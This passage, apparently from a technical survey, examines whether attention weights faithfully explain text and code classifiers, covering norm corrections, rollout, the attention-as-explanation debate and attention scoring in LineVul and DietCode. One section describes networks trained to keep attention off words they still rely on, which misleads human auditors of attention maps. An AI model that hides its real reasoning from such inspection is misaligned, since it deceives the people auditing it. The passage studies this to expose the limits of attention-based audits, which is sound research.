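*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) provides some evidence that mixing causes part of the disagreement. It compares an ordinary LSTM, a network that reads text word by word, with one trained to keep the vectors of different words more distinct. On film reviews, the correlation between attention and gradients was 0.71 in the ordinary LSTM and 0.83 in the modified one. Across all the paper's datasets, the correlation rose by an average of 65% in relative terms. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, given the previous point about gradients.

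### Weighting by vector norms

In a transformer, the attention weight doesn't multiply a token's vector directly. Each head first passes the vector $x_j$ through two learned matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, and the output at position $i$ is

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W_V + b_V)\,W_O.$$

A token with a large weight adds almost nothing if $f(x_j)$ is close to zero. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore proposed measuring the norm, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, of what each token adds.

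Using weighted norms would correct the ranking in the three-statement example. If we treat the evidence values as one-dimensional vectors, the weighted norms are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, which puts the second statement first and exactly matches the sizes of the three blanking effects. But a norm is never negative, so the third statement looks like weak support even though it counts against the label. With more dimensions, a vector at right angles to $w$ can also have a large norm but no effect on the logit.

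The correction made a large difference for BERT's special tokens. BERT's input has a classification token at the start and a separator token after each segment, and earlier work had found that these tokens attract a great deal of attention. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages and found that $f(x)$ tends to be short where the attention weight is high. The rank correlation between the weight and the length of $f(x)$ was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the classification token and −0.25 for commas and full stops. Much of the attention on these tokens therefore has little effect. Because the weights must sum to 1, the network cannot set them all to zero, but it can get a similar result by putting most of the weight on a token that adds nothing.

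For all other tokens the correlation was −0.06, so the lengths don't systematically cancel the weights, though they typically vary by about 22% around their mean. The correction may not help much if someone ignores the special tokens and looks only at large differences between ordinary ones. Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the correction on a German-English translation model by pairing each English word with the German word that contributed most to it. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with norms.

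Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, applied the method to CodeBERT, a BERT-style model trained on six programming languages and accompanying text. They used 5,000 snippets each of Java and Python. As in BERT, the special start and end tokens had high attention weights but contributed less than identifiers and symbols once the norms were included.

Saad and Sharma took pairs of tokens with a strong link in CodeBERT's attention tables and counted how many had the same parent in the syntax tree. In the best head of the second layer, 83.4% of pairs did when links were measured by norms, compared with 54.8% for weights. In the fourth layer, the figures were 76.7% and 38.8%. Weights did slightly better in a few layers, including the third, at 34% against 27.9%. The norms were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a fixed cut-off for strong links may select different numbers of pairs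 for the two measures, which could explain part of the gap. The result is a good reason to distrust raw weights as a picture of what CodeBERT combines, but because the test concerns only grammar, it doesn't show that norms identify the statements behind a classifier's label.

### Rollout and flow

Norms correct a single layer. To trace attention through many layers back to the original tokens, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two methods. Both start from the fact that a transformer adds each token's old vector back onto the output of the attention layer, a shortcut known as a residual connection. They give the old vector and the attention output equal shares. If $W_\ell$ is the attention table of layer $\ell$, averaged over heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix, the adjusted table is

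$$A_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2} W_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2} I.$$

*Attention rollout* multiplies the adjusted tables together:

$$R = A_L \, A_{L-1} \cdots A_1.$$

Entry $(i, j)$ of $R$ is the product of the weights along a path from input token $j$ to position $i$ in the last layer, summed over all such paths. The calculation that turned 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.34 and 0.66 was one step of this kind. *Attention flow* treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest amount that could flow between $j$ and $i$, where each path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows. Flow takes much more computation, which grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so doubling the length of a program multiplies the work by about sixteen.

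Abnar and Zuidema tried both on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token, recorded the change in the model's confidence, and computed rank correlations between these changes and attention over 2,000 sentences. They also compared attention with gradients in this model and in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that classified film reviews.

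| Scores | Blanking, verb model | Gradients, verb model | Gradients, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, first layer | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout, last layer | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow, last layer | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Rollout and flow clearly beat raw attention from the last layer of the verb model, but they hardly beat raw attention from the first layer at predicting the effect of blanking. The vectors haven't mixed yet in the first layer, so most of the benefit seems to come from getting back to the original tokens, which a reader could do in this model by looking at the first layer. For DistilBERT, none of the scores was of much use.

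The equal split is one likely cause. A follow-up study, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021), measured how much of each new vector comes from other tokens rather than from the token's own old vector. In BERT, the measured share from other tokens was 19%, compared with 97% when estimated from attention weights alone and 49% under rollout's assumption. In RoBERTa, whose architecture CodeBERT uses, the measured share was 16%.

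The 19% mixing rate from Kobayashi and colleagues seems to clash with the finding of Brunner and colleagues that a token's own share falls to 30.6% after one layer, but the two measures differ. Brunner and colleagues added up the influence of every other token separately, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues took the length of the other tokens' combined vector, in which opposing contributions cancel. Mixing also compounds across layers. If a token kept 81% of its vector in each of 12 layers and never got any of the rest back, it would end with about 8%.

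*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) combines the corrections. It fine-tunes BERT for three text classification tasks and compares several versions of rollout with a gradient measure. Standard rollout had average rank correlations with that measure of −0.24, −0.05 and 0.13, so on two of the tasks it did worse than a random ranking would be expected to. Replacing weights with norms raised the correlations to 0.48, 0.55 and 0.48. Also using the measured size of the residual connection, instead of assuming an equal split, raised them to 0.73, 0.75 and 0.66.

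Correcting attention scores for only part of what a layer does can make them less reliable. Each layer rescales its vectors twice. When Modarressi and colleagues included only the first rescaling, the correlations with gradient-based scores fell sharply, to −0.21, −0.06 and 0.08. Including both raised them to 0.77, 0.78 and 0.72. Even this best version omits most of what the feed-forward part of each layer does, and it was again tested against gradients rather than the effects of deletions.

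Depth can also make attention rankings less specific to the classifier. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026), each row of $R$ gives one position's weights on the input. If $\kappa$ is half the largest total difference between any two rows, then every row lies within $2\kappa$ of the average row. Biccari and colleagues found that $\kappa$ shrinks with depth in transformers trained to predict people's age from metabolic data. When $\kappa$ is small, the classification token's row gives nearly the same ranking as any other token's row. The ranking then describes which inputs spread widely through the network rather than which ones the classifier drew on. They present rollout as a diagnostic of how attention spreads, and explicitly not as a faithful attribution.

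Rollout and flow also leave out $w$, which is the main defect of raw attention. *AtMan* (2023) notes that rollout does not take the output into account. When *AtMan* adapted rollout to a generative model answering questions about a text, rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which changes the attention and measures the effect on the answer.

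One way to account for the output is to multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the logit with respect to that weight. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, show that these products are a first-order approximation to what the attention table contributes to the logit. For the three statements, the gradient equals the evidence, so the products are 0.3, 0.6 and −0.1, which match the blanking effects in order and sign. In a deep network the approximation holds only locally. Eggen and colleagues also set negative gradients to zero before using the products, which discards the evidence against the label.

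### Different weights, same output

The three statements have attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the logit is 0.8. Weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 would give the same logit (0.1 + 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.8), but the second statement would then have the highest weight instead of the first. If two different sets of weights give the same output, it's unclear why anyone should treat either as the explanation.

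Brunner and colleagues proved that this is the normal situation for long inputs. Write a head's output as $A\,T$, where row $j$ of $T$ is the transformed vector of token $j$. If the head works in $d_v$ dimensions, $T$ has rank at most $d_v$. With $n$ tokens, each row of $A$ has $n$ weights, which can change in at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions without altering the output or the sum of the weights. Because softmax weights are all positive, they stay positive after a small enough step in any of these directions. BERT and CodeBERT have heads with 64 dimensions, so for the 100 tokens of the bubble sort method there are at least 35 such directions.

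Brunner and colleagues proposed *effective attention*, which removes the part of the weights that has no influence on the head's output:

$$A^{\perp} = A - \text{projection of } A \text{ onto } \{\tilde{a} : \tilde{a}\,T = 0\}.$$

In BERT, the correlation between effective and raw attention falls as the input grows beyond 64 tokens. Effective attention also lacks raw attention's peak on separator tokens in the middle layers, which fits the norm-based finding that attention to these tokens contributes little to the output. Effective attention can be negative and needn't sum to 1, so a heatmap can't show it as each token's share of the total. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant, "efficient" attention, which removes the ambiguity of different weights giving the same output but keeps the weights a probability distribution.

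The proof doesn't fully carry over to real models, because it allows any weights that would produce the same output from the given vectors, while a network has to compute its weights from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) makes this objection and finds that whether the weights are unique depends heavily on the size of the key vectors. Many of the alternative heat maps may be impossible to produce from any queries and keys.

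The two sets of weights for the three statements give the same output on the intact program, but a reader who can run the classifier on edited programs can tell them apart. Deleting the second statement lowers the logit from 0.8 to 0.29 under the first set. Under the second set, it lowers the logit to −0.4, which would flip the label.

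## What did the dispute over attention in text classifiers settle?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, showed that text classifiers often give almost the same output under very different attention weights, and argued that people should not treat the weights as explanations. The classifiers labelled film reviews, news stories and hospital notes, but their design resembled that of many program classifiers. An encoder produced one vector per word, an attention layer pooled the vectors, and a final layer chose the label. Replies to the paper began to appear within months.

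### Attention compared with gradients and deletions

Jain and Wallace first checked whether the words with the most attention were also important by two other measures. These were the gradient of the output with respect to each word and the change in the output when a single word is deleted, which they called leave-one-out. Their main encoder was an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, so each word's vector picks up information from the rest of the text. For comparison, they tried an encoder that processes each word separately.

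They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.4 means that the rankings put 70% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Ranges in the table cover the two labels of a task.

| Task | Gradients, LSTM | Deletions, LSTM | Gradients, separate words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, good or bad | 0.43 to 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67 to 0.68 |
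| Posts on hockey or baseball | 0.07 to 0.21 | 0.06 to 0.20 | 0.75 to 0.79 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes or not | 0.40 to 0.42 | 0.41 to 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Questions that need two facts | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |

With the LSTM, attention agreed only modestly with gradients and with deletions, and on the two-fact questions it did no better than chance. Gradients and deletions agreed more closely with each other than with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average, so noise in those two measures can't fully explain why attention agreed with them so weakly.

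Attention weights agreed much more closely with gradients when the encoder kept the words separate. Some of that increase is automatic, since a word's attention weight is a factor in its gradient. But agreement with the effects of deleting words also rose, by about 0.375 on average. This is good evidence that much of the disagreement arises because the encoder mixes word vectors before the attention layer.

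Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights, leaving the rest of the trained network fixed. Shuffling a text's weights among its words often left the output almost unchanged, even when a single word had held most of the attention. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", with the same output. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that don't overlap. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum.

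In one notable exception, moving the attention did change the output when the network predicted that a patient had diabetes, probably because a few words in the notes were decisive. Jain and Wallace also conceded that gradients and deletions aren't ground truth, that how strong a correlation "should" be is subjective, and that the network might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights itself.

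### Removing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention identifies the important inputs to the attention layer, whatever the encoder has done to the words before that point. Their networks sorted questions by topic or predicted the rating in a review, with five or ten possible labels. Serrano and Smith set chosen attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1 without changing any vector, so the deletion formula applies exactly.

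Removing the item with the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, and in the exceptions the two items tended to have similar weights. But the changes were often tiny, even when the weights differed by 0.4. In the networks that attended over sentences, 84% to 90% of texts kept the same label after either removal, although the texts averaged only about 4 to 16 sentences.

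Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention until the label changed. This often changed the label sooner than removing items in random order, but ordering them by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight worked better. For every network with an encoder, the gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order was. This gradient roughly measures an item's evidence for the chosen label, so evidence alone was a better guide than attention alone. Multiplying the two often worked slightly better still.

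The encoder made a large difference here too. With no encoder, attention did about as well as gradients, or better. With a recurrent encoder, which carries information across the whole text, the label often stayed the same until a large share of the words had been removed. Results for an encoder that mixed each word only with its close neighbours fell in between. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is far from a fail-safe indicator.

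### Weights that a network would really produce

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the alternative weights. A network computes its attention with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text independently of those parameters. The average film review in their data has 179 words and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings produce the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers one explanation among possible others, and that the existence of another doesn't make it false.

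That last argument works better for plausibility than for faithfulness, since two different accounts of a decision can both convince people. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves accept that if a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, studying its attention doesn't tell us how it got from input to output. But they disputed whether anyone had shown this for a real model, and they proposed four tests.

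In their simplest test, Wiegreffe and Pinter fixed all the attention weights at the same value and retrained the network. The F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news topics, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes. They argued that where equal weights work just as well, there's no point in asking whether the learned ones explain anything. They also trained eight copies of each network from different random starting points, to see how much attention varies when nobody is trying to change it. The weights were fairly stable on short film reviews. For patients without diabetes they varied a lot between copies, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less impressive.

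Next, they trained a network to imitate the original's outputs while moving its attention elsewhere, using the loss

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b).$$

The first term measures how far the copy's outputs $\hat y_a$ are from the original's, $\hat y_b$, and the second measures how far apart their attention weights are. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the copy harder to attend differently. Training such a copy is much harder than adjusting the attention weights text by text, because one set of parameters has to work for every text, but it largely succeeded. On long film reviews, a copy reached an average divergence of 0.615 out of a possible 0.69, with an F1 score of 0.905 compared with 0.902 for the original. On diabetes, a copy could reach 0.409 without lowering the F1 score, but pushing the divergence to 0.646 lowered the score to 0.690.

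In their remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the attention weights from one network to a simpler one that processes each word separately. If the weights pick out useful words, the simpler network should perform better with them. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
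| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary weights helped on every task. The altered ones were worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews, so ordinary training seems to put attention on words that carry information about the label. But this is mainly a fact about the texts, since a word can be a good clue for the simple network even if the LSTM didn't use it. The network that attended differently was as accurate as the original on long reviews, so a reader couldn't tell from its accuracy that its attention map was bad.

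Later work found problems with the imitation test. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that a copy forced to repeat the original's outputs, including its mistakes, tends to exploit the same patterns in the data and so ends up with similar attention, which makes attention look more stable than it is. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) extended the method to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but failed to produce different weights. Attention may be harder to change in those tasks, or this way of searching may not work there.

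### Hiding a word from the attention map

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, agreed that weights a network never produces prove little. They trained networks to produce misleading weights of their own accord. They picked a set of words that the network needed for its task and added a penalty for attending to them:

$$-\lambda \log(1 - \text{total attention on the chosen words}).$$

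One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Pruthi and colleagues removed many of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so that gender became a useful clue. An LSTM classifier was 96.4% accurate with words such as "she" and "Mr" available and 93.3% accurate without them. With ordinary training, it gave these words 50.3% of its attention. When training penalised attention to them, it gave them 0.08% and was still 96.4% accurate, so it must have been using them. In another task, the pronouns alone determined the label, and the penalty reduced BERT's average attention on them from 80.8% to under 0.001% while its accuracy stayed at 99.9%.

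The networks got around the penalty in different ways. In the pronoun task, Pruthi and colleagues set the LSTM's remaining attention on the pronouns to zero, and it still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, because the encoder had already copied the information into neighbouring words. A network with no encoder couldn't copy information between words. It had instead made the pronouns' vectors much longer, so that even a tiny weight let them contribute enough, and its accuracy dropped to about 50% when those weights were set to zero. Comparing vector norms as well as weights would reveal the long vectors but not the copying.

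Hiding the words sometimes reduced accuracy. The LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6% when it judged film reviews with an irrelevant sentence attached and the penalty covered the whole review. BERT lost no accuracy, and Pruthi and colleagues suspected that the smaller networks lacked the capacity to hide the words and judge the review at the same time.

They also showed attention maps for the surgeon task to three graduate students. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the ordinary maps and 0% when they saw the manipulated ones. They rated the manipulated maps almost as trustworthy, at 2.67 out of 4 compared with 3.00. The sample was very small, but the students agreed with one another almost perfectly.

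These experiments prove that a network can use a word even when its attention on that word is low. They don't show that networks do this without being trained to. Misleadingly low attention is probably a bigger concern for an auditor who didn't train the model than for a developer who did.

### Why the results depend on the task

Attention affects performance more in some tasks than in others. In English-German translation, Pruthi and colleagues found that replacing learned weights with equal ones lowered the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) from 24.4 to 18.5. In most of the text classification tasks above, equal weights lowered F1 by a few points or less. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, therefore doubt that results from text classification apply to tasks where attention is crucial.

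However, a network can depend on its attention layer even when the weights rank the inputs poorly. Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations came from question answering, where attention ought to matter a lot. This may be partly because their measure, Kendall's tau, counts every pair of words equally, and a 761-word news article has a great many pairs in which neither word matters. The weights could be highest on the few decisive words and still produce a low tau because the other words are in the wrong order.

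Repetition also affects how much deleting a sentence changes the classification. As Serrano and Smith point out, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which would be enough to classify it. Removing the most attended sentence then changes nothing, even if the network was using it, so a low deletion effect in such a text reflects the repetition as much as any fault in the attention. The diabetes notes, by contrast, contain a few telling words and no substitute for them.

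### The case for attribution methods

Bastings and Filippova thought the dispute was about the wrong tool. In most of the papers, the goal is to show a model's developer which inputs mattered most to a prediction, and the developer needs faithfulness more than plausibility. Attribution methods exist for this purpose. They generally follow the computation from the input words to the output, whereas attention weights describe one point in the middle. Researchers also often test attention by comparing it with gradients, but if gradients are good enough to serve as the standard, researchers could use them directly.

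A plain gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in a word's vector. Multiplying it by the vector itself estimates how much that word contributed. Even this can fail when a network is so confident that its output hardly responds to small changes. Integrated gradients avoid the problem by averaging over $m$ steps between a blank input $b$ and the real input $x$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f\!\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - b)\right)\cdot (x_i - b_i).$$

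Defenders of attention usually argue that the scores take no extra work to obtain. Bastings and Filippova reply that a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass.

Bastings and Filippova's argument is persuasive, but it doesn't show that any particular attribution method is faithful. They endorse none and note that some give unreliable results. Deletion has its own weakness, since the output may change because the altered text is unlike the text the network was trained on, rather than because the missing word was important. Bastings and Filippova also accept that attention may be useful for other goals, such as helping people do a task faster.

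### The dispute since 2025

Eggen and colleagues ran the comparison implied by Bastings and Filippova's argument, using BERT classifiers of film reviews and news. They masked the words that each method ranked highest and measured how far the model's output fell. Raw attention did notably worse than SHAP, an attribution method that estimates each word's contribution by masking many different combinations of words. Attention from the classification token, multiplied by its gradients, did as well as SHAP within the margin of error and needed only one forward and one backward pass. Attention weights can therefore be useful as part of an explanation even when they explain the output poorly by themselves.

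Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, tried to use attention maps to study how language models represent relations such as the one between "dog" and "Labradoodle", but gave up on the method. When they shuffled the token vectors or added noise to the raw attention scores, the maps still looked linguistically structured. A sensible-looking map is therefore weak evidence that the model has found a sensible relation. They also found that the vector at each position grew much less similar to its original token by the middle layers, and they conclude that links between positions in deep layers can't be read as links between words. That may be a little strong, since Brunner and colleagues could still recover most of the original tokens from BERT's last layer, but the loss of similarity does mean we can't simply assume that these links connect words.

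Other researchers have moved from viewing attention to intervening on it. In the studies that Kadem and Zheng review, researchers switch off one attention head at a time, or replace its output with an average, and see what the model can no longer do. Kadem and Zheng still consider attention maps useful as a source of hypotheses that interventions can test. But the interventions mostly address a different question, because switching off a head shows whether the model needs that head and doesn't rank the words or statements in the input.

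Some classifiers still present attention as the explanation for their predictions. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) describes one that reads a description of a court case and predicts which laws apply. For each law, it displays at most three sentences, the most attended one from each of three heads. For a law against theft from a building, it highlighted a sentence in which the complainant finds a room open and the machinery in it missing. Pawar and colleagues acknowledge the dispute and side with Wiegreffe and Pinter. They test their explanations by removing the highlighted sentences and by asking people.

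The design by Pawar and colleagues avoids two problems with ordinary attention. A separate model turns each sentence into a vector on its own, so the vectors don't contain information from neighbouring sentences. Each law has its own attention weights, so explanations can differ between laws. The weights still don't show whether a sentence counts for or against the law. This matters because they expect users to discard predictions whose explanations make no sense, and on their Indian dataset fewer than half of the predicted laws were correct. A user could easily keep a wrong prediction because a sentence in its explanation looks relevant.

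### What carries over to program classifiers

The findings about mixing and Pruthi and colleagues' result should both carry over to program classifiers, because they concern the networks rather than the English language. Someone could train a vulnerability detector that relies on variable names or comments while its attention map shows almost no weight on them, so low attention on such clues doesn't prove that a detector ignores them.

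The sizes of the correlations are harder to compare between studies, and the labels given to them can mislead. Bui and colleagues called their average of 0.65 for sorting programs strong, while Jain and Wallace called theirs weak. But the first is a Pearson correlation and the second is a Kendall's tau, which is usually lower on the same data. For bell-shaped data, a Pearson correlation of 0.65 corresponds to a tau of about 0.45. Attention weights aren't bell-shaped, so the conversion is rough, but it puts the sorting result near the top of the range that Jain and Wallace found for deletions with the LSTM. Statement size may also have inflated the sorting result.

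How much of the evidence in code is repeated probably depends on what the classifier uses. The bubble sort method has only one comparison and one swap, so deleting the right statement should have a large effect on a network that recognises the algorithm from its logic. A network that relies on a name like `swapped` might find it in four statements and lose almost nothing if one were deleted.

Code tasks also differ in whether they need attention at all. Replacing code2vec's learned weights with equal ones lowered its F1 by nine points, a bigger drop than in any of Wiegreffe and Pinter's text tasks, so the learned weights at least pass Wiegreffe and Pinter's simplest test. Recognising which exercise a program solves may be more like sorting news by topic in not needing attention, since Mou and colleagues did well on that task without an attention layer.

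## How are token scores turned into statement scores?

With attention pooling, scoring a statement only requires deciding how to combine the weights inside it. A transformer has far more weights to combine. CodeBERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it computes about 1.5 million weights for the 100 tokens of the bubble sort method plus a start and an end token. A tool that shades the method's twelve lines has to reduce these weights to twelve numbers, and there are many ways to do that.

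### The choices on a small matrix

Take two lines of Python from inside a loop, `x = 7` and `break`. The model receives their four tokens with a summary token in front. This is the classification token of the earlier sections, and its final vector is what the classifier reads. Suppose one head has these weights:

| Row | Summary | `x` | `=` | `7` | `break` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
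| `x` | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| `=` | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| `7` | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| `break` | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A token's row holds the attention it *pays*, meaning the weights in the average that updates its vector. Its column holds the attention it *receives*, meaning its weight in everyone's averages. The same table can put either line on top:

| Line score | `x = 7` | `break` |
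|---|---|---|
| Attention paid, summed over the line | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Attention paid, mean per token | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Attention received from all tokens, summed | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Attention received from all tokens, mean | 0.83 | 1.0 |
| Attention received from the summary token, summed | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Attention received from the summary token, mean | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Received attention fits the usual reading because it measures how much other vectors take from a token. Whether to sum or average it over a statement's tokens depends on what the score is for. A sum is the natural choice for predicting the effect of deleting a statement, because the deletion formula for attention pooling contains the statement's summed weight. A mean suits someone who can read or keep only a limited number of tokens and wants the most attention per token.

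Taking the mean removes the effect of length, so a line that holds only a closing brace can score as high as a loop header. Summing favours long lines, as described earlier, and the tokeniser can make this worse. CodeBERT's tokeniser splits rare words into pieces. *LineVul* (Fu and Tantithamthavorn, 2022) gives the example of a function name, `unPremulSkImageToPremul`, that becomes eight tokens. A line that calls this function adds eight weights to its score for the name alone, while a call to `copy` might add only one.

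The choice between all rows and the summary token's row matters most in the last layer. The classifier uses only the summary token's final vector, so the other rows of that layer have no effect on the label. Summing all the rows mixes the one that affects the label with perhaps hundreds that don't. In earlier layers the other rows matter too, because they shape vectors that the summary token attends to later.

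The ranking of statements can also depend on the layer. Suppose the table above comes from the first layer, and that in the last layer the summary token's weights are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 on the tokens of `x = 7` and 0.1 on `break`. Using the summary token's weights, `break` scores higher in the first layer (0.5 to 0.3), but `x = 7` scores higher in the last layer (0.7 to 0.1) and when we add the two layers (1.0 to 0.6). Last-layer weights are closer to the decision, but by then each vector mixes information from several tokens. In the first layer each vector still represents a single token, so the raw score between any two tokens depends only on those tokens and their positions.

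### The row-sum trap

The first line of the second table is 3.0 against 1.0 because one line of code has three tokens and the other has one. Any attention matrix would give the same result, because the softmax makes each token's row sum to 1, so a line's summed score equals its number of tokens.

It is an easy mistake to make, since it takes only a swap of two indices. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* defines $A_{i,j}$ as the attention that token $i$ puts on token $j$, with a softmax over each row. It then gives the score of token $i$ in one layer with $H$ heads and $J$ tokens as

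$$r_i = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{J} A_{h,i,j},$$

and adds up these scores within each line. Read literally, the inner sum is always 1, so every token scores $H$ and a line of $N$ tokens scores $HN$. The 2026 journal version prints the same formula as the 2025 preprint.

For the bubble sort method with 12 heads, the formula gives the inner loop's header a score of 228, the outer loop's header 204, the comparison 180, the line `a[j] = a[j + 1];` 144 and a closing brace 12. These scores would be the same for a trained network, an untrained one or one trained to recognise something else. A reader would probably still find them quite convincing, because they pick out the nested loops and the comparison of neighbours.

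The experiments almost certainly used the other direction. For one detector trained and tested on the same collection of functions, the paper's measure of overlap between high-scoring and labelled lines was 0.1208 with first-layer scores and 0.0992 with last-layer scores. Line lengths don't change between layers, so code that followed the printed formula would have given the same number for both. The accompanying text also describes the score as attention "assigned to" the token, which suggests received attention. The indices were most likely swapped in print. If so, the error affects people who reimplement the method from the formula but not the published results.

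Dividing each line's score by its number of tokens tests for the mistake. If the result is the same for every line, the sum ran along the rows. The mistake is harder to spot if the code drops the special tokens' columns before summing. In the small example, `x`, `=` and `7` would then each score 0.7 and `break` would score 0.6. These scores vary, but they only measure how much of each token's attention goes to tokens other than the summary token.

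### LineVul: twelve layers or twelve heads?

LineVul is a vulnerability detector for C and C++ that Fu and Tantithamthavorn built by fine-tuning CodeBERT. When it flags a function, it ranks the function's lines by attention. Fu and Tantithamthavorn write that they combine the self-attention scores from all 12 encoder layers, then add up the token scores on each line. But according to *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, LineVul uses only the first layer.

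LineVul's scoring code supports the second account. A tutorial from Captum, a software library for interpreting neural networks, shows that a model of this kind can return softmax-normalised attention tables for all 12 layers and all 12 heads. LineVul's code takes the first entry of that output, the first layer, and then the first entry of that layer, the first program in the batch. This leaves twelve tables, one per head, which the code adds up in a loop under a comment that refers to layers. CodeBERT has as many heads as layers, so the loop would run twelve times either way and the number of iterations doesn't reveal the mismatch.

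Within each table the code adds the rows together, which gives column totals, so it measures received attention and avoids the row-sum trap. It also sets the scores of the start and end tokens to zero. For a line $\ell$, the score is therefore

$$\text{score}(\ell) = \sum_{i \in \ell}\;\sum_{h=1}^{12}\;\sum_{j} A^{(1)}_{h,j,i},$$

where the superscript marks the first layer. Compared with the formula in the previous section, the order of $i$ and $j$ is reversed.

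LineVul pads short functions to 512 tokens, and the sum over $j$ includes the rows for padding. The usual implementation of CodeBERT uses a mask to set all weights *on* padding to zero, but the padding positions still have their own rows of weights on the real tokens. For the bubble sort method, 410 of the 512 rows would be padding, and in the first layer they would all be identical, because every padding position starts with the same vector. About 80% of the attention in the line scores would then come from one repeated row that doesn't correspond to any code. Summing only over the rows of real tokens would fix this.

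The model processes at most 510 tokens of code, so longer functions are cut off. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* uses a test set in which 426 of 1,055 vulnerable functions exceed this limit. Lines beyond the cutoff have no attention score, so a tool has to rank them last or leave them out, whatever they contain.

Testing can show whether LineVul's scores are useful for finding vulnerable lines. Even if they are, the ranking could be a poor account of how the detector reached its decision, because first-layer attention comes before nearly all of the computation that leads to the label.

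### DietCode: a weighted average that barely weights

In *Diet Code Is Healthy*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made different choices at almost every step. They wanted to know which code CodeBERT attends to, so that their method, DietCode, could shorten programs by cutting the rest. They averaged the attention each token receives over all layers and heads, and collected these averages across more than 100,000 Java functions. Among tokens that appear at least 50 times, the averages ranged from $5.43 \times 10^{-5}$ for `coverage` to $2.94 \times 10^{-2}$ for `boolean`.

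To score a statement $S$, they considered a plain mean of its tokens' attention $a(t)$, but worried that it would give too much influence to unimportant tokens. They used a weighted average instead:

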